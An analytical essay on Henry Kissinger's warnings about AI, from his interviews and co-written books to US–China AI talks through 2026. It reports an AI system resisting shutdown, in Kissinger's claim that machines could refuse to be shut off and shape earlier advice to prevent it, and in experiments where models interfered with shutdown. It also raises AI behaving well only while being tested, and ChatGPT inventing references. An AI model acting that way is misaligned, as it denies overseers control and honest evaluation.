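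Speed makes mistakes harder to correct. Kissinger told TIME that an attack may come faster than a human brain can analyse it, which gives each side "an incentive to make it automatic", though neither wants a weapon that acts on a judgement its owners might not make. He called this a vicious circle. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. He had minutes to think, whereas an automatic response would have removed him from the decision.

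The argument about automation repeats the book, which warns of a "drive toward automaticity". In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels quotes the book's proposal that the major powers agree on ways of "maximizing decision time" in a crisis and leave final responsibility for advanced weapons with human beings. In the TIME interview, Schmidt proposed mutual limits on how fast the systems run. Neither he nor Kissinger said how one side would check that the other's software kept to those limits. Kissinger had raised the same difficulty in 2019 about counting software.

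### Deterrence and the summer of 1914

The Financial Times published its interview with Kissinger in the column *US and China must heed Kissinger’s stark warnings* (2021). He said nuclear deterrence had been conceivable because there was "some symmetry between the damage on each side". He thought neither side knew enough about AI even to tell whether China was ahead, or what China could do if it were.

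Deterrence doesn't strictly need symmetry. France built a nuclear force far smaller than the Soviet one on the theory that it had only to threaten more damage than a conquest of France was worth. But an attacker must be able to estimate the damage it would suffer in return, so Kissinger's worry is better founded if he meant that AI makes this estimate impossible. Even then, a government tempted to cripple China or the United States with AI would still have to reckon with that country's nuclear missiles. This argument is more definite than the book's, which asks when superiority in AI stops being meaningful but doesn't answer.

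Kissinger compared the present with 1914 in both interviews, but he explained the outbreak of war differently. He told TIME that the powers had planned their mobilisations so finely that "once this thing got going, they couldn't stop it" without putting themselves at a disadvantage. He told the Financial Times that Britain and Germany knew so little about each other's aims that an assassination in south-eastern Europe could set off a war. Talks can reduce that kind of ignorance, but war plans that put whoever pauses at a disadvantage have to be changed.

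Kissinger had long been fond of the mobilisation story, and his *Diplomacy* (1994) has a chapter on the "military doomsday machine". He overstated it to TIME. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled Russia's general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July 1914, after a telegram from the German emperor, and ordered it again the next day when his ministers and generals pressed him. So people could stop the process, at least for a day. This makes the comparison more useful for AI, since an automatic system would leave no time to hesitate.

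### The "deepest concern" and the remedies

Although Kissinger was a strategist, his "deepest concern" about AI was its effect on human thinking rather than war. In his last answer at the Council, he said that people had made many of their greatest discoveries, such as quantum mechanics, by struggling with a problem for years and working through improbable alternatives. He worried that AI would make knowledge so easy to obtain that people would leave "the conceptual final thinking" to AI. He wanted the human mind to remain at least an equal partner, but added, "I don't know how to do that."

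The book also discusses the concern that people delegate their thinking, but spreads it across many pages on search engines, solitude and childhood, while Kissinger put it above everything else. The mathematics of 2026 gives this concern some support. Aaronson writes that some researchers and graduate students had organised their whole research programmes around proving the conjecture, and that people would very likely have succeeded with more years. He was disappointed that they did not prove it first, and wondered when anyone would have time to digest so many solutions. But the experts who worked through the proof and explained it in writing were still doing conceptual work, though at a later stage than before.

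Kissinger proposed three remedies at the Council: leading figures should form a national group on AI, companies should study the implications of what they discover, and the United States and China should start talking. The national group had been his main proposal in 2018. The company studies resemble his wish at MIT for research institutions to look beyond their immediate problems. He did not say who would read the studies or what a company should do if its findings were alarming.

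His model for the groups was again the nuclear seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech. He now added that these had mattered because academics at that time felt they were "part of a governmental process". He told the Financial Times that the philosophical basis for that kind of discussion was "evaporating". Another difference is that by 2021 companies, not universities or governments, had built most of the leading AI systems. Professors could work out what a warhead would do from published physics, but they would need a company's permission to examine its AI model.

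Kissinger gave his best argument for US–China talks when a member asked about the human side of diplomacy. He said arms control had been a way for the two sides to "educate each other", and that by thinking through how someone might evade an agreement, they had discovered ways of preventing catastrophe. This suggests talks are worth holding even if they produce nothing that inspectors can verify, which partly answers his own objection of 2019. He also saw a new risk in such talks, because a government that warns its rival about a danger may teach the rival something it had not yet developed. He said he did not know whether China's leaders were open to them.

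### Where Kissinger and Schmidt differed

Schmidt and Kissinger presented themselves as partners, but they wanted different things. Schmidt told the Council that China had gone from a near-peer in AI to a peer, and that the West was in a race to build general intelligence, a system that chooses its own problems to work on. He expected it in about fifteen years and wanted the United States to have it first. Kissinger replied that Americans should ask "not just about who is technologically ahead" but what the lead was for, since a lead is not decisive if the country that has it can't explain its use. Schmidt's National Security Commission had already published a 756-page report, but Kissinger was still asking for a group to study the question. *The Age of AI* proposes a commission to pursue both men's aims, keeping the country competitive in AI and studying what AI does to culture.

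Kissinger and Schmidt also disagreed about monopoly. Kissinger told TIME that he stood by what he had once said at Google about one company's power over information. At the Council he said that technology companies tend towards monopoly and that no country will accept another's monopoly in a major technology, so each should have "significant capacity, but not a dominant capacity". Schmidt wanted American and Western values to be "the dominant values in the platforms that we use every day". To counter misinformation, he proposed tracing where each item came from and ranking the best at the top. Someone would still have to decide which items were best, which is the power Kissinger had objected to.

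TIME's interviewer told Schmidt that Google had helped create the speed he was now warning about. "I did, I am guilty," he answered. He said he had also failed to foresee that governments would use the internet to interfere in elections. Kissinger asked what he would have done if he had known. "I don't know," Schmidt said, then suggested different products, lobbying and speeches.

At the Council, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked how American policy on AI could advance democratic values. Kissinger said that a government's first objective must be security, so that no other government gains hegemony. On values, he said, "I don't yet know how to approach it." He thought he and Schmidt might be at the beginning of an answer in another two years, but he died three weeks before then. Schmidt said that he had publicly ridiculed the European Union's draft rules on AI as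 tough enough to kill the industry there, and that the West should write down what it cares about and make sure it wins.

### The reviewers

Rotenberg had published his review three days before he asked that question. He accuses the book of treating AI's advance as inevitable and playing down bias, and points out that Schmidt had attacked the European rules especially for trying to make AI transparent. He also objects to the book's statement that search engines serve their users' interests, which leaves out advertising. The omission is serious in a book by a former head of Google, and odd because Schmidt spoke frankly at the Council about how the pursuit of revenue shapes social media.

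Other parts of the review are less fair. Rotenberg writes that the book wants people to accept it when an AI refuses them credit without explanation. But *The Age of AI* calls such decisions "Kafkaesque" when nobody can explain them, and says that explanations give people meaning and purpose. He is more persuasive on the book's proposal to license AI systems that pass tests. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise an emissions test and limit their emissions only during it, and an AI system might also behave well only while being tested.

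Military reviewers were divided. Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, found little that was new for experts but thought the implications for national security deserved attention. Sutherlin (2023), in *The Age of AI*, called the book nebulous. The book advises governments, universities and companies to set limits, and Sutherlin replied, "I guess the question is 'How?'" The strategy chapter gives some answers, recommending that rival leaders talk regularly, compare their doctrines and protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack. But the book gives neither side a way to find out whether the other has kept a human in charge, which is where arms control most needs an answer.

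## The last warnings, November 2022 to October 2023

### Words for a president

In the last year of his life, Kissinger began to suggest what leaders should say to each other about AI. He first did so on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, at a forum in Washington National Cathedral called "Man, Machine, and God". The cathedral's *Ignatius Forum* page lists Schmidt and Anne Neuberger, one of President Biden's deputy national security advisers, among the other speakers. David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist and one of the hosts, reports in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* that Kissinger, then 99, called himself "obsessed" with limiting AI's destructive power. Kissinger said that unless the leading powers found ways to limit it, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe."

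Ignatius writes that Kissinger spoke "by video connection", but The Georgetowner's *Man, Machine, and God* (2023) describes his remarks as "pre-recorded". Ignatius also asks him a question in The Georgetowner's account, so the remarks were at least partly a conversation. Ignatius may have interviewed him over a video link beforehand, which would make both descriptions right, but this is not in either account.

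Kissinger imagined Biden telling Xi Jinping that one of their problems outweighed the rest: "you and I uniquely in history can destroy the world by our decisions". Since neither side could gain a unilateral advantage, he argued, they should start from the principle that "we will not fight a high-tech war against each other". "Uniquely" is wrong, because Nixon and Brezhnev could also have destroyed the world, and Kissinger negotiated between them. Not everyone on the programme accepted that an advantage was impossible. Schmidt told the same audience that the United States was "slightly ahead in AI" and added, "I want us to win."

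The pledge avoids the difficulty Kissinger had raised in 2019, because nobody has to count anything to make it. But he did not define a high-tech war. Any war between the United States and China would involve cyberattacks, drones and satellites, so the pledge comes close to a promise not to fight at all. Neither government was likely to make one, since China has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force and Biden had said the United States would defend it. Kissinger's experience with such promises was mixed. In June 1973 he helped negotiate an agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to avoid confrontations that could lead to nuclear war. Four months later, during a war in the Middle East, he chaired the White House meeting that put American forces, including nuclear ones, on worldwide alert.

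As a more practical next step, Kissinger suggested that each government create a "relatively small" institution to inform its leader about the dangers. The two institutions could be in touch about how to reduce them. He had wanted an American group since 2018, but a Chinese counterpart in contact with it was a more specific idea than his earlier calls for talks. American officials say China won't discuss limits on its nuclear weapons until it has caught up with the United States and Russia, which Ignatius mentions as an obstacle. Beijing might accept an institution like Kissinger's sooner, because it would only inform its leader and wouldn't set limits.

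Kissinger also told the audience that nuclear weapons, for all their destructiveness, lack AI's capacity for "starting themselves" based on their own perception of danger. The contrast is useful because a missile stays in its silo until someone launches it, whereas a weapon that recognises targets can fire when its sensors detect a match. But people have to build the weapon that way and switch it on, and governments can decide not to. Kissinger exaggerated how far they had gone when he said that fighter planes could already fight air battles "without any human intervention". AI had beaten a human fighter pilot in a simulator in 2020, but the US Air Force did not let it fly a modified F-16 until a few weeks after the forum. Its first dogfight in the air against a human pilot followed in September 2023, with safety pilots on board.

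He made the same argument a month later in an essay for The Spectator. Country Squire's *A Response to Henry Kissinger Part II* (2023) summarizes the essay as arguing that autonomous weapons can define threats and start their own war, and that human input will be negligible once computers decide and carry out strategy.

### Advice that nobody can check

ChatGPT let Kissinger question an AI himself. In February 2023 he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher described the results in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal. They explain that such a program learns to predict the next word in a text and is then tuned by its developers with feedback from people. It answers fluently but gives no sources. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology, it made up five and gave the wrong date for the only real one.

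Kissinger and his two co-authors feared that such confident prose would lead people to trust machines too much. Their experiment also pointed to a remedy, since Kissinger could spot what the machine had invented because he knew what he had written. They urged people to develop the "ability to challenge the outputs of AI systems" through scepticism, training and practice.

In a passage wilder than anything in his reported talks, the essay suggests that because observation creates reality in quantum theory, machines that observe faster than people may speed up the evolution of reality. In physics, a measurement is an interaction with an instrument, and it makes no difference whether a person, an AI or nobody reads the result.

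In his interview with Ted Koppel, which CBS broadcast on 7 May, Kissinger sounded less sure that people could challenge AI. *Henry Kissinger On A Potential Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (WNU Editor, 2023) reprints the exchange. Koppel said that although the United States had declared it would always insist on human control of AI, this was impossible in practice. Kissinger called human control "a highly desirable objective" but said AI's speed would make it "problematical in crisis situations".

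Koppel overstated the American promise. In 2022 the Biden administration had committed to keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. For other autonomous weapons, Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and doesn't forbid machines from selecting targets. Kissinger didn't draw this distinction either, although his point about speed depends on it. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and navies have let machines handle that defense for decades. But a president whose submarines can survive a first strike doesn't need to order retaliation within seconds.

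CBS described a war in which AI recommends something that the president and his advisers consider "horrifyingly unwise". Kissinger also told Koppel that "in relying on the answer, we cannot double-check it", because people cannot review everything the machine has learned. But a president can't review everything a general knows either, and can still ask what a plan assumes, have others look for flaws in it, and refuse it. In CBS's example, the advisers have already seen that the advice is bad. Wrong advice that looks sensible would be more dangerous, and checking it properly may take longer than the crisis allows. The February essay had treated such checking as a skill that people could learn.

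He also told Koppel that he was "trying to do what I did with respect to nuclear weapons", which was to call attention to their importance. *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* (Bove, 2023) suggests that this campaign might be one of the last pieces of his legacy. His 1957 book had not only called attention to nuclear weapons but also proposed a strategy of limited nuclear war, which he later reconsidered. He had no strategy to propose for AI, and he almost admitted this when Koppel asked about an arms race. In earlier arms races, he said, "you could develop plausible theories about how you might prevail", but this was "a totally new problem intellectually".

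### Machine-made pandemics and the off switch

The Economist published its interview with Kissinger on 17 May. Bove's (2023) report on it in Fortune quotes him as saying that a military confrontation between two such powers would historically have been inevitable. He thought mutually assured destruction and AI made it avoidable this time, so he now treated AI as a reason for restraint as well as a danger.

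He then said that the world was at the beginning of a capability "where machines could impose global pestilence or other pandemics". He did not explain how. In an essay published that October, he and Graham Allison asked whether AI would enable "individuals or small groups" to produce viruses that kill on a scale once reserved for great powers, and said that nobody could answer with confidence. The essay's version, in which people make the virus with AI's help, is easier to defend than the interview's claim that machines could impose it, because a program that designs a virus still needs a laboratory to make it.

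Kissinger's other new claim was that machines which "can refuse to be shut off" were now within reach. Once machines recognised this possibility, he said, they could "build it into their advice prior to the contingency". He probably meant that a system which expects to be switched off could shape its earlier advice so that nobody would want to do it, or be able to. A system pursuing almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist even if it has no desire to live. Kissinger said that "many genius scientists" believed this and that "they know more than I do".

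This claim went well beyond his writing. "The Metamorphosis" and *The Age of AI* both say that AI has no intentions of its own, and the February essay only asks, "What if an element of malice emerges in the AI?" Experiments since 2025 have found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, sometimes against explicit instructions. How often they do so depends heavily on the model and the wording of the task. Kissinger took the claim on trust, and it has held up better than most of the technical examples he chose himself.

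### Friendly interviewers

*Ted Koppel on the complicated legacy of Henry Kissinger* acknowledges that Koppel had covered Kissinger for more than fifty years and become a friend. Isaac Chotiner of The New Yorker challenged Koppel about the tone of the May interview; his objection concerned Kissinger's record in office. Outside the Beltway's *Chotiner Eviscerates Koppel on Kissinger* reprints Koppel's answer that there are times when "you have to ease up just a little bit", and that a hundredth birthday is one. Koppel had raised the charge of criminality only as the opinion of colleagues at CBS. He did put to Kissinger an old remark that Cardinal Richelieu would have "much to answer for" if there was a God. Kissinger replied that every difficult political decision "has an element of ambiguity".

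On AI, the exchanges mostly support the complaint. Koppel did challenge Kissinger, but by taking the more pessimistic view that human control was impossible, which made Kissinger's answer sound moderate. In the published exchange, Koppel then moves on to the arms race without asking how a president might keep control. At the cathedral, Ignatius asked whether Kissinger was optimistic that people would control the machines. Kissinger said he was, in the sense that "if we don't solve it, it will literally destroy us". This was a reason to try, but he gave no reason to expect success. Neither account of the evening reports a follow-up question, or anyone asking what would count as a high-tech war. Fortune's article gives Kissinger's answers to The Economist without the questions, so readers can't tell from it how hard the magazine pressed him.

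### Beijing and "The Path to AI Arms Control"

In July 2023 Kissinger, now 100, flew to Beijing. He met the defence minister, Li Shangfu, the month after Beijing refused to let Li meet his American counterpart, according to the BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties*. On 19 July he discussed Taiwan, Ukraine and AI with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, according to Caixin Global (2023). The state newspaper Global Times says only that the two men "exchanged views" on AI. Kissinger met Xi the next day. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), does not mention AI, but such summaries leave out a great deal, so he may have raised it.

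On 11 October 2023, Wang Jisi, a scholar of international relations, visited Kissinger at his New York office. In a tribute republished by Peking University, Wang recalls that Kissinger suggested that the American and Chinese governments, and private institutions in both countries, hold talks and do joint research on AI's risks. Kissinger offered to coordinate the American side of the private talks himself.

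Two days later, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) set out Kissinger's most detailed programme. Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had advised the Pentagon under Reagan and Clinton. Kissinger and Allison reject pausing AI development, abolishing it or putting it under a global authority, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They compare these ideas to the American plan of 1946 to hand atomic weapons to a United Nations agency, which Moscow rejected. They write that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Kissinger knew of a partial exception from 1969, when he was national security adviser and Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Nixon could do this because he had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

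The essay proposes that Biden and Xi meet privately around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would tell the other how he judges the risks, what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it stops its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise both. In Washington, a national commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would follow.

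This programme omits the pledge not to fight a high-tech war. That makes it less ambitious than the cathedral speech but more realistic, because two leaders can compare their safeguards without promising anything about Taiwan. The agency is harder to reconcile with the essay's argument that AI is "conceptual" and difficult to observe. But Kissinger and Allison also say only the United States and China have the computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, and inspectors could measure that capacity.

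In "The Path to AI Arms Control" (October 2023), Kissinger and Graham Allison call for restraints before machines "begin to set their own objectives", which some experts expected within five years, or by October 2028. Kissinger had claimed in 2018 that AI already did this. The later forecast is more careful but hard to check, because the essay does not say what would count as setting objectives. A program that divides a task into steps, for example, already chooses some of its intermediate aims.

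On 19 October, at the Alfred E. Smith dinner, a Catholic charity event in New York, Kissinger named AI as one of the three most pressing problems for leaders, along with China and the war in Ukraine. "Created by man, it has the capacity to destroy humanity," he said (Griffin, 2023, *Kissinger at Al Smith Dinner underscores AI growth*). This was blunter than his essay with Allison six days earlier, in which they only asked whether AI would threaten humanity's position. He also told the diners that AI "removes all obstacles to accuracy and distance", yet the essay describes Cold War missiles that could cross the world in thirty minutes and satellites that could locate a target to within inches.

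Kissinger wrote his last book, *Genesis*, with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former senior executive at Microsoft. It came out a year after his death (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024). It is harder to compare with his speeches because a reader can't tell which of the three men is behind a given judgement. The book discusses whether people should become more like machines or machines more like people, and returns to the human questions of his 2018 essay, whereas his last talks and interviews were mostly about war.

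### From San Francisco to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Allison writes in *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life* that this gave Kissinger "some satisfaction". Kissinger died two weeks later. Wang Jisi gives him and Allison part of the credit for the agreement. This is generous, since their essay was only a month old, although Kissinger had also discussed AI in Beijing that summer. Officials held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

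The Lima statement addresses the danger Kissinger described at the cathedral, a weapon that starts itself, but it covers only nuclear weapons and has no means of verification. Allison (2024), in *The National Insecurity of AI*, gives a reason to think such understandings are still useful. During the Cold War the United States put electronic locks on its warheads so that nobody could fire them without the president's authorisation. It wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have hit American cities. Similarly, each government now benefits if the other keeps a person in charge. But the statement does not remove the doubt Kissinger expressed to Koppel. A leader with a few minutes to decide and only an AI's analysis to go on may have little real control.

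The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* objected to Kissinger and Allison's plan on political grounds, doubting that Washington could persuade Beijing to help control AI while restricting China's access to the technology. Events in 2026 partly address this doubt. AI was on the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought the administration was right to put it there. In September, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported what Fortune called the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had already met in Geneva. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Xi told him that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account covered by Stan (2026) in *'Always under human control'*.

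The two governments then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 19 November, at their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it, and Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The two leaders remained far apart on wider rules, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

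The chip restrictions did not prevent the talks, and the two leaders were discussing AI face to face, as Kissinger had asked. But he and Allison had also warned that AI was advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations, and three years after the San Francisco meeting the two governments were still at the stage of agreeing to set up guardrails.
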